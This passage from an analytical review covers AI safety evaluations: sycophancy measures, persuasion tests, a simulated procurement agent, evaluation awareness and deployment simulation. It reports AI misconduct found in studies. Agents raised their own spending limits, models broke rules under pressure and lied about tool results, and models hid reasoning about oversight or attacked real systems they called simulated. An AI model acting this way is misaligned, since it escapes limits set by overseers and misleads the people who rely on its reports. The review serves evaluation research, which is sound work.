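The three groups of statements also correlated differently with trust. People trusted obsequious chatbots less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the two studies) and excited ones more (0.24 and 0.25), while uncritical agreement had almost no relationship with trust. Adding the three together therefore hides effects that run in opposite directions. And because "supported A's viewpoint" raises the score even when A is right, a high total shows that readers find a chatbot sycophantic but doesn't show that it misled anyone.

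In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) tested replies ranging from critical to what they call hyper-sycophantic and found that people's trust was highest somewhere in between.

### Whether the measures agree

No study appears to have correlated abandoned answers, flattery and social validation across the same set of models. *Syco-bench* comes closest. Its four tests measure how often a model sides with the user against a friend, mirrors the user's position, favours an idea because it is the user's, and plays along with delusions. Across models, the four scores were generally weakly correlated. The tests may capture separate behaviours, or some may be poor measures of sycophancy. Unreliable scores could also explain the result, even if the behaviours were closely related.

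Other evidence is less direct. *SycEval* found Gemini 1.5 Pro the most sycophantic of three models, and *ELEPHANT* found Gemini 1.5 Flash the least sycophantic of 11. Ye and colleagues describe these as opposite rankings of the same models, but Pro and Flash are different models, which may partly explain the contrast.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three benchmarks on the same models at several stages of training. When three text-predicting models were trained to follow instructions, their scores for abandoning correct answers fell by 8 to 18 points, while their scores for echoing opinions rose by 8 to 20 points and their scores for social sycophancy rose by 27 to 35. A developer could therefore report that this training made a model either less or more sycophantic, depending on the benchmark.

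Models at the earlier stage often write incoherent text, which the researchers filtered out, so the filtering may explain some of the change. The finished models were more consistent across the three benchmarks, where OLMo 3 always scored highest or tied for highest. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion.

Even a strong correlation between two measures would not settle whether the scored response is the failure at issue if the same scorer produced both. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Gemini models, found a correlation of 0.40 between sycophancy and untruthfulness. One judge model produced both scores at the same time, so the paper treats the correlation as a pattern in that judge's ratings rather than an independently verified effect on accuracy.

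### Sycophancy and users' decisions

People worry about sycophancy largely because it might lead users to make worse decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with about 1,500 participants and 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting a company's earnings. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either immediately or after a few minutes with a chatbot, which was either ordinary or instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

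The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it tended to agree with and flatter users in all 30 tasks. Yet it narrowed the gap between people with opposing leanings by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had expected the gap to widen.

The more sycophantic chatbot raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%, and the narrowing almost disappeared. Sycophancy therefore did affect decisions, but the ordinary chatbot also gave people useful information. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to it improved their accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who are used to chatbots expect some slant and allow for it.

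The sycophancy score was better at comparing the two chatbots than at predicting how either would affect users' decisions. Most experts would have got the direction of the effect wrong if they had known only that 62% of the considerations supported the user. Results from short conversations about economic tasks may also not apply to advice about politics or a failing marriage, where people might be more eager to hear that they are right.

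The share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on decisions best, and flattery predicted it worst. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot distorts users' decisions would therefore learn more from counting the arguments the chatbot omits than from measuring its flattery.

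## How test prompts differ from real use

A persuasion test covers only the situations its authors chose, even if its prompts and scoring are sound. A company's failure rate also depends on how often each situation comes up among its own users:

production failure rate = Σ (share of use in situation i × failure rate in situation i)

The overall failure rate in production is the failure rate in each situation multiplied by that situation's share of use, added up over every situation. A persuasion test estimates the failure rate in a few situations. It doesn't estimate how common those situations are in real use, because researchers decided how many of the test conversations would contain persuasion.

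The formula comes from software engineering, where the shares of use are called the operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies it to language models and distinguishes two purposes of testing. Debug testing looks for faults, so it favours difficult or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing estimates how often a system will fail in use, so its cases have to reflect that use. The difference matters because some faults rarely cause failures. In a study of nine IBM software products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Most persuasion tests are closer to debug testing.

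The mix of prompts affects estimated reliability more for some models than for others. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) varied the assumed mix of two sets of reading questions. GPT-4o's estimated reliability changed clearly with the mix, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed fairly stable.

### What a 16-point lift adds

The Wharton rates can illustrate the formula, combined with invented figures for real use. Suppose 10 in every million conversations contain a borderline request like those in the 2026 study. Suppose also that the model complies 35.3% of the time without persuasion and 51.3% with it, and that every compliant reply is a failure.

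| Borderline requests that carry persuasion | Failures per million if nobody used persuasion | Added by persuasion | Total per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.53 | 0.08 | 3.61 |
| 50% | 3.53 | 0.80 | 4.33 |

The 0.08 is 10 requests × 5% × 0.16. The tenfold difference between the two rows comes entirely from how often users try persuasion.

If only 5% of borderline requests contain persuasion, about 98% of the failures would have happened without it. The company would then gain more by improving the model's refusals of plain requests than by training it to resist flattery. But a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 8 extra failures a day in the first case and 80 in the second, which may be too many if each one could injure somebody.

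### Users who try again

The formula counts conversations, but someone who gets a refusal can start another one. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With three tries, that chance is about 73% without persuasion (p = 35.3%) and 88% with it (p = 51.3%). With ten tries, both figures are above 98%. On these assumptions, persuasion reduces the number of tries a persistent user needs but barely affects whether they eventually succeed.

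The tries are probably not independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, also assumes independence to estimate failure rates from repeated answers to one prompt, but calls this a practical approximation. Conditions at the service, such as limits on how fast a user can send requests, may link one answer to the next.

A bigger problem is that 35.3% is an average over different models, substances and prompts. If a model always refuses half of the requests and grants the other half 70.6% of the time, the average is still 35.3%. But at least one of three tries at the same request succeeds only 49% of the time, because repeating a request doesn't help with the half it always refuses. A refusal earlier in the same conversation may also make another refusal more likely, and the company may suspend the account. But a user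 who learns from each refusal and rewords the request may do better than the formula suggests.

For ordinary users, the relevant failure rate is an average across situations, weighted by how often each one occurs. A hostile user looks for the situation with the highest failure rate and keeps returning to it. In the Wharton study, such a user would choose commitment, which got 83% compliance, rather than a random principle. A shop's past records could badly underestimate fraud, because a trick that hardly any customer has used can become common once somebody posts it online. Zhao treats security against attackers as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

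### Social pressure in a simulated workplace

Some researchers have tried to make the test situation itself more like real use. For *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models play Penny, a purchasing assistant on a company's Slack, a workplace messaging service. Ten of the models were open-weight. The system prompt told Penny to find good value on a tight budget. It also contained a note from the legal department about an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. An employee then asked which of five vendors should supply printer toner:

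| | Three uncertified vendors | Two certified vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $2,800 to $3,100 | $5,200 and $5,800 |
| Delivery time | 2 or 3 days | 7 or 8 days |
| Customer reviews | Good | Decent |

The certificate is for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Choosing a certified vendor counted as compliance with the regulation, so a high compliance rate is good here, whereas high compliance with a persuasive request is usually bad.

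The test used three wordings of the regulation. The first was a command to use certified vendors, the second only told the model that the state had enacted a regulation, and the third added that following it was not mandatory. Each wording appeared either with no mention of a fine or with a fine of $2,400, $4,800 or $7,200 and an audit described as unlikely, possible or likely, respectively. This made 12 conditions, and each model answered 25 times per condition.

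Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models. This range overstates how much the models differ in their willingness to break rules, because in a third of the conditions the prompt allowed the company to use any vendor. With the command alone, average compliance ranged from 77% to 100%, and five of the twelve models never chose an uncertified vendor.

The mix of conditions also affects which model looks better. Mistral Small 3.2 complied about 87% of the time across all 12 conditions and Grok 4.1 Fast about 63%. With the command alone, Grok complied 100% of the time and Mistral 93%. A company that writes its rules as commands might therefore choose the wrong model if it relied on the overall figures, which weight all conditions equally.

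Mentioning a small fine could make a model less likely to follow the command. Gemini 3 Flash always chose a certified vendor when the prompt mentioned no fine, but did so only 34% of the time when an unlikely audit carried a $2,400 fine. The rate returned to 100% when the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. The cheapest certified vendor cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one, so risking the smaller fine cost less on average than complying. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, where more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine. Five other models chose a certified vendor 100% of the time, whatever the fine.

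### Managers, colleagues and deadlines

The researchers then kept the informational wording and added pressure from inside the company. Averaging their published rates over the twelve models and four levels of fine gives these results:

| Added to the prompt | Chose a certified vendor |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% |
| News that another office had been fined | 90% |
| News that another office had broken the rule and escaped an audit | 58% |
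| A manager's permission to use any vendor | 34% |
| A board policy that put cost savings first | 13% |

These effects are large, but not all of them come from social influence. Under the board policy, staff were not to let a fine stop them when its expected cost was lower than the cost of complying, which is close to an instruction to break the rule. News of a fine at another office is also evidence that audits happen, so a model that only weighed costs would respond to it too.

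The urgency test has a similar problem. When the employee needed the toner quickly and the fine was small, no model chose a certified vendor more than 9% of the time. Okamoto and colleagues call this a universal vulnerability. But the employee had also said that delivery in seven or eight days was too slow, which ruled out both certified vendors. A model could follow the regulation only by missing the deadline, so the result shows how models resolved that conflict rather than how they respond to being hurried.

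The paper also states that neither standard benchmarks nor developers' descriptions of their training predict where a model will fall in the range. As evidence about the descriptions, it cites models trained mainly as agents and models presented as safe assistants, both of which appear at both ends. It gives no benchmark scores or correlations. With only twelve models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so even a moderately useful benchmark could look useless. The advice to measure rule-following directly is still sensible, because nobody has shown that a general benchmark can replace direct measurement.

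### How realistic the workplace is

The simulated workplace fixes several weaknesses of simpler persuasion tests. It gives the model a job, written rules and a commercial reason to ignore them, and the pressure comes from people who might apply it in a real workplace. The score is also easy to check because it depends on whether a vendor has the certificate.

Much of the test is still artificial. Penny only recommends a vendor, so no money is spent and no purchasing system can reject the order. The certified vendors are worse on price, reviews and delivery, which is a sharper conflict than many real purchases would involve. The researchers left out answers that named no vendor, which made up 0.2% to 12.7% of answers depending on the model. They also claim that the Slack setting keeps models from behaving as if they were being tested, but they didn't measure this.

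Nearly all the results come from one toner order. A check of four of the models with other goods found little difference between routine supplies and safety equipment. But one of the four, GLM 4.7 Flash, chose a certified vendor for 48% of toner orders and only 16% of orders for mixed routine supplies, with the same medium fine in both cases. With 25 answers per condition, some of that gap may be chance.

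Most importantly for a forecast, the study cannot show how often managers waive environmental rules or employees invent deadlines. It gives better failure rates for the formula, but a company still has to find out from its own records what share of its use involves each situation.

### Instructions, tools and safeguards

A company's system prompt can greatly change the result. In one version of the procurement test, the employee claimed to be the department head and approved an exception. With no fine mentioned, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B chose a certified vendor only 9% of the time. After the researchers added an instruction to follow the law regardless of what users asked, it chose one every time. The same instruction raised Grok's compliance by an average of 76 points across the kinds of pressure tested, but GLM's by only 7. Testing models without the company's instructions could therefore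 change their ranking as well as their compliance rates.

An agent's tools and permissions determine what it can do when something blocks its task. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task that exceeded their spending limit, which only a person was supposed to be able to raise. The agents often raised it themselves. The abstract reports this for ten frontier models, while PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports it for nine out of ten. Nobody had to persuade the agents to do this, so a persuasion test that scored only their replies to a manipulative user would have missed the failure.

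Safeguards outside the model can make production safer than a test suggests. If the refund agent wrongly approves 2% of false claims and a separate check stops 90% of those payments, the shop pays 0.2% of false claims. This assumes the check works as well on persuasive claims as on others. A human reviewer who reads the same convincing story as the agent might offer little protection. In the procurement study, however, 96% of the recommendations that broke the rule mentioned the rule, so a reviewer could have spotted most of the problems.

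### Long conversations and memory

A test that ends after the model's first answer can also make the model look more dependable than it is over a longer conversation. With the informational wording and a small fine, GPT-OSS-120B recommended a certified vendor 96% of the time. When the employee replied that a manager wanted the cheapest option, the model kept to its recommendation in only 14% of cases.

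Two models can behave equally well on average but at different points in a conversation. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 20-turn conversations with a simulated user who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In the ChatGPT product, both models suggested outside help about equally often. GPT-4o suggested it most around the fourth turn and less and less after that, while GPT-5 suggested it more as the conversation went on. Someone whose delusions are getting worse probably needs the suggestion more at the end.

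Memory between conversations is harder to test, and researchers often switch it off so that one trial can't affect the next. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats for this reason, so they couldn't check their suspicion that memory could make a model more likely to reinforce delusions. Testing the refund agent without memory leaves the same gap. If the shop's software saves notes about customers, the agent may treat a man as a manager in April because he claimed to be one in March.

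### Chat products and programming interfaces

Most researchers send prompts through an API, which lets software query a model directly. Most people use a chat product, which may add its own system prompt, filters and web search. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared GPT-5.3 Instant through the API and through the chat product. They used 401 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers several kinds of safety. They asked each question three times in each of four conditions, which gave 4,812 responses.

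| Accuracy | API | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, no web search | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, web search | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, no web search | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, web search | 80.6% | 84.4% |

The gaps between API and ChatGPT results are only two to four points, but web search reversed the direction of the gap on SafetyBench, so a researcher couldn't correct API results by subtracting a fixed amount. Much of the disagreement between the interfaces is also variation that appears when the same question is repeated, which changed the answers to up to 21% of questions within a single condition. On BBQ without search, pairs of answers disagreed 13.0% of the time across interfaces, compared with 8.9% within the API and 10.0% within ChatGPT.

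Kirgis and colleagues studied conversations closer to social influence than those questions, none of which involved persuasion, and found that the interface mattered much more. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in ChatGPT. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in ChatGPT than through the API. GPT-5 behaved better than GPT-4o in both, but API testing exaggerated the difference.

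The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because the study had only 14 conversations per combination of model and interface, and the two human graders' overall scores correlated at just 0.52. A larger problem for forecasting is that the API's behaviour changed over time. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour through the API. In October, under the same model name, the balance was roughly the reverse, so even a careful test in August could have been almost useless for predicting the model's behaviour that autumn.

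### Training a model to sound warm

Companies sometimes retrain a model to make it friendlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models tuned for warmth had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher but scored similarly on benchmarks. The report says this suggests that some harms appear only in deployment.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real conversations, had a model rewrite the replies in a warmer style, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the original and the warm models questions about facts, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

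The average effect was smaller than the headline range. Warm models had error rates 7.4 percentage points higher on plain questions and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. The gap grew to 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. Training on the same conversations with cold replies caused little or no loss of accuracy, which suggests that warmth, rather than retraining in general, caused the extra errors. System prompts that told a model to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects.

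Making the models warmer hardly changed their scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on general knowledge. The warmer models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A company could therefore make its agent friendlier, rerun a standard refusal test and miss the errors this change introduced.

Ibrahim and colleagues found these errors in the laboratory with existing sets of questions, so testing before launch can catch them. The result shows that common benchmarks measured the wrong things. A shop that wants a friendly refund agent, for example, can run its persuasion tests on the friendly version.

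It is less clear how much harm the errors would do in real use. Ibrahim and colleagues note that their tests may overestimate the risk if people rarely combine personal disclosures, emotion and factual questions in one message. Deployment simulation, which would replay the openings of real past conversations to the warmer model, would include such messages about as often as users sent them.

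## Whether models behave differently because they recognise a test

Another advantage of real conversations over invented ones is that a model is less likely to take them for a test. If recognising a test changes what a model does, a persuasion test may poorly predict how the shop's refund agent treats customers. Psychologists have long worried that people also behave differently when they know they are being tested.

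### Demand characteristics

In a 1962 paper, the psychologist Martin Orne described how cooperative people become once they agree to take part in an experiment. Acquaintances who agreed to do a favour and were then asked for five push-ups tended to ask "Why?" Others who agreed to take part in an experiment and got the same request tended to ask "Where?" Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues from which participants could infer what an experiment is expected to show. People who pick up these cues may produce the expected result because they want the study to succeed.

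One of Orne's checks was to describe the procedure to outsiders and ask what they would do. If outsiders can predict the result, the participants could have guessed it too. Milgram's obedience experiment does well on this check, since the students who read about it wrongly expected almost nobody to reach 450 volts. The participants could still have guessed the result, though, because they had cues that a written description leaves out.

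Language models can respond to such cues. One of Bose's models began to follow a wrong majority only after the prompt named the conformity experiment. But the comparison with people fails in two ways.

Milgram's participants knew they were in a study, even though much of what he told them about it was false. Nobody has to tell a model whether a conversation is a test, so it may fail to recognise a test or mistake a customer for a researcher.

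The motive also differs, since Orne's participants wanted to help science. The nearest equivalent in a model comes from training, where developers reward some replies over others and the model may learn to work out which reply will be rewarded. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) points out that this guess can be wrong. A model may correctly identify a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions and still conclude that following them will be rewarded. Spotting a test could therefore shift a model's result in either direction, whereas human participants who guess the hypothesis usually shift the result towards it.

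### Three measures

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in at least three ways:

1. Whether a model can identify a test when someone asks it to.
2. Whether it mentions being tested in its written reasoning, without being asked.
3. Whether its behaviour changes as a result.

Only the third biases a test score directly. Let a be the share of test conversations in which the model recognises the test. Let c₁ be its compliance rate in those conversations, and c₀ the rate it would have had in the same conversations if it had not recognised the test. Then

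bias = a × (c₁ − c₀)

A model can recognise every test and still have a bias of zero, if it behaves exactly as it would have anyway. If it recognises only one test in ten, but then refuses requests it would otherwise have granted half the time, its bias is −5 percentage points.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports the first two measures for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model read each finished conversation and classified it as a test or real use. Automated monitors then searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also searched for any reasoning about oversight, such as how somebody might grade or monitor the reply.

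| Type of conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for exploiting flaws in scoring | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four tests of capability | 98.89% to 100% | 0% | 0.84% to 29.06% |

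The classifier recognised nearly every traditional test, so they all do about equally badly on the first measure. Results on the other measures vary widely. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in about a quarter of the scheming conversations and in none of the capability ones, although a copy of it could identify both kinds as tests. Knowing that a test was recognisable was therefore not enough to predict whether the model would mention it.

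The classifier also had an easier task than a model in the middle of a conversation, since it read the whole exchange and was asked whether it was a test. It relied largely on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". A persuasion test written as a customer's refund chat would have neither, so the figures near 100% may not apply to it.

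Many of the 5.38% of real conversations that looked like tests involved users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. If a model behaves differently whenever a conversation looks like a test, it may do so in about one real conversation in twenty.

Simulated deployment came close to real use on all three figures, differing by at most a factor of 2.6. This is good evidence that replaying real conversations removes most of the cues that a model is being tested. It doesn't show how much those cues distorted the results of the older tests.

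### What written reasoning can miss

A model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. OpenAI found this hard to rule out in o3, an earlier reasoning model. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, reasoning about oversight appeared in 54.9% of samples late in one stage of training, but in only 2.7% from the released model. Misaligned actions, those that went against the developers' intentions, fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI had not yet found a way to tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to leave its reasoning about oversight unwritten.

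A model's choice of words can also make it hard to detect that it has recognised a test. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever might be grading it, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to notice. A search for the word "test" would have missed these passages.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes,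 without writing out any working. The previous best was about six minutes. A model that can do this could presumably also work out that a conversation is a test without writing it down.

Some researchers therefore examine models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. This shows that internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the difference affects the models' replies. Some of the difference may just reflect the prompts' format.

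The highest figure for unprompted awareness comes from the same UK AISI work. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, 凤凰网科技 reports. This figure can't be compared with the 26.80% for GPT-5.2, because the tests differ and considering a possibility is weaker than stating a belief. It also doesn't show what the model did next, and a model that suspects a test may still behave as usual.

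Anthropic has published a figure closer to the third measure. An automated investigator examined readouts of Mythos 5.2's internal activity, and a judge scored how much awareness of being tested had shaped the model's behaviour. In 43% of audit transcripts, the score was high enough to connect that awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong forum post, cheema (2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect. The objection is right, because a changed choice could be a refusal, an agreement or a slightly longer explanation, and each would bias a compliance rate differently.

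These figures also cast doubt on claims that one model is safer than another. If recognising a test makes models more cautious, a model that recognises more tests will look safer, even if it treats real users no better.

### Which way the bias runs

The usual fear is that a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, so tests underestimate failures. UK AISI reported that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7, two earlier Claude models, spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests, but it could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they recognised an evaluation.

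A model may also comply more because it recognises a test. It may treat the scenario as fiction in which nobody can get hurt, or as a test of how well it follows instructions. In both cases the test overestimates failures in production.

The best evidence on which way behaviour shifts when a model suspects a test comes from *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), a study of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model. In its reasoning, the model sometimes suspected a test of capability (whether it followed instructions) and sometimes a test of safety. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it suspected a capability test than when it suspected a safety test.

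That gap could also arise because some requests look more dangerous, leading to both thoughts about safety and refusals. To address this, the researchers inserted such thoughts into the model's reasoning and let it continue. Ten of the 11 inserted thoughts moved compliance in the expected direction, and the main comparison gave a difference of 21.9 points. This is evidence that the thoughts affect compliance, although an inserted thought about being tested on instruction-following is also a strong hint to follow the instruction. The study covers one model and did not test persuasion.

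Models don't always behave very differently when they recognise a test. As o3 went through training, it reasoned more about oversight in several tests, but its rate of misaligned actions stayed about as high as before.

A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, but with real internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's September 2026 review of four other incidents likewise found that Claude models had discounted evidence that the systems they broke into were real.

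In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. A test failure therefore remains important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the scenario as a simulation. The refund agent might also reason that a real customer is fictional and issue the refund.

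### Persuasion prompts in invented scenes

Several of the 2026 Wharton prompts ask the model to imagine being a student in a scene. An invented scene could raise compliance, because the model takes the request as fiction, or lower it, because fiction is a well-known way to try to get round refusals. Among the control prompts, several scenes got much less compliance than the bare request, while the social proof control got more, which suggests that both effects may occur. Other differences in wording may explain these results, so they don't show that recognising a test had any effect.

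A bias that affects a persuasive prompt and its control equally cancels out of the lift. If adding persuasion makes a test easier to recognise, the lift may also include the model's reaction to being tested.

In the following invented example, the model recognises the test in 10% of control conversations and 40% of persuasive ones:

| Effect of recognising the test | Control | With persuasion | Lift |
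|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Complies 20 points less often | 28% | 42% | 14 points |
| Complies 20 points more often | 32% | 58% | 26 points |

The test would overstate the model's resistance to persuasion in the second row and understate it in the third. Both rows have the same recognition rate, so measuring recognition alone would not show which correction to apply.

While developing their prompts, the Wharton researchers saw models recognise flattery, which is different from recognising a test. An agent that notices a customer's flattery in a test may also notice it in production, so a shop testing the agent wants to measure the refusals that result. Refusals that depend on the agent suspecting that the customer is a researcher would mostly disappear in production.

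A claim of authority that sounds like a textbook example may lead a model to recognise both manipulation and a psychology test. Meincke and colleagues probably reduced both kinds of recognition when they made their prompts subtler, but by unknown amounts.

### What nobody has measured

No persuasion study appears to report separate results for conversations in which the model suspected a test and those in which it didn't. We therefore don't know whether evaluation awareness inflated the 16-point lift in the Wharton study, reduced it, or had no effect.

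Researchers could start by splitting existing results by whether the model considered that it might be in a test, at least for models whose reasoning they can read. This would work badly for a model that nearly always considers the possibility. If Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of 500 conversations, only 20 would remain for comparison, and a compliance rate based on 20 conversations can have a margin of error of about 22 points. The Qwen researchers' problem would also remain, because a suspicious request may cause the model both to suspect a test and to refuse.

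Their solution would also suit persuasion tests. A researcher could insert the same thought about being tested into the model's reasoning in both the control and the persuasive conversations, then compare the lift from persuasion with and without that thought. Thoughts about a safety audit and about a fictional exercise would need separate runs, because averaging their results could hide large effects in opposite directions.

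## What comparisons of tests with live systems show

The most direct way to check a persuasion test is to compare its scores with how the model later behaves in production. No published study seems to have done this. One obstacle is that most persuasion tests come from researchers outside the companies that hold users' conversations, and those companies keep the conversations private.

Some evidence comes close to showing whether persuasion tests predict failures in production. OpenAI has compared forecasts of many kinds of failure with what later happened in ChatGPT, but it did not study persuasion separately. Researchers, journalists and companies have also described agents that gave way to social pressure in live or nearly live settings, but they did not report persuasion-test scores for the same agents.

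### Forecasts from replayed conversations

Deployment simulation avoids most of the cues that give older tests away. It also produces a forecast that can turn out to be wrong. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did it in five steps:

1. They took a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message and discarded the rest.
2. The new model wrote the next reply.
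3. An automated audit searched these replies for kinds of failure that nobody had tracked before.
4. For each kind of failure, they fixed the instructions of an automated grader and counted the replies that failed. That share was the forecast.
5. After the launch, they ran the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compared the two rates.

Fixing the graders matters because a change of scorer can move a failure rate more than a change of prompts.

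The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool had returned. Williams and colleagues made their forecasts for the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 launches in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they revised the forecasts after the launch to make the simulation more realistic, but fixed them before looking at the results.

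The study compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used the previous model's rate of each failure as the prediction for the new model. The other used OpenAI's existing pre-launch tests, which consist of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave.

OpenAI chose the prompts for these difficult-prompt tests because they had led to failures, whether or not the user had applied any social influence, and no prompt had a matched control. These were therefore not persuasion tests, and their record can't show how well a persuasion test would have predicted the same changes. Like the Wharton tests, though, they used requests selected for being hard to handle.

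### Predicting which way a failure rate will move

A company deciding whether to launch a model first wants to know whether each failure will become more or less common. The difficult prompts covered nine categories, which over three launches gives 27 cases to predict:

| Change in the real failure rate | Cases | Simulation right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
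| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

The simulation was nearly always right about the larger changes, while the difficult prompts did about as well as chance. Neither method did much better than chance on the smaller changes.

The gap between 12 and 7 comes from only two categories. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism, where the prompts produced no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Two more were on help with violent wrongdoing, and both methods missed the sixth. Without the extremism cases, the score is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. But those cases do count against the difficult prompts, because a test on which every model scores zero can't rank the models.

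### Predicting how common a failure will be

The forecasts of actual rates were much less consistent. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies:

| Failure | Previous model's rate | Simulation's forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
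| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from the previous model's rate. But it underestimated calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

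Overall, the simulation predicted failure rates no better than a baseline that assumed they would stay the same. Before seeing the results, Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would do better. It was more accurate than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The error score gives most weight to common failures, so this result depends heavily on one category, fabricated facts. Without that category, the simulation's average would have been better than the baseline's, though perhaps not by more than chance.

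The researchers also corrected a copying error that had favoured their method. They had recorded the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Even with the wrong figure, their method's advantage had not been statistically significant (p = 0.20).

The simulation predicted failure rates better than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This would be more useful if a company knew in advance which categories would change. If it trusts the simulation for every category, it will be misled about some failures whose rates were going to stay about the same.

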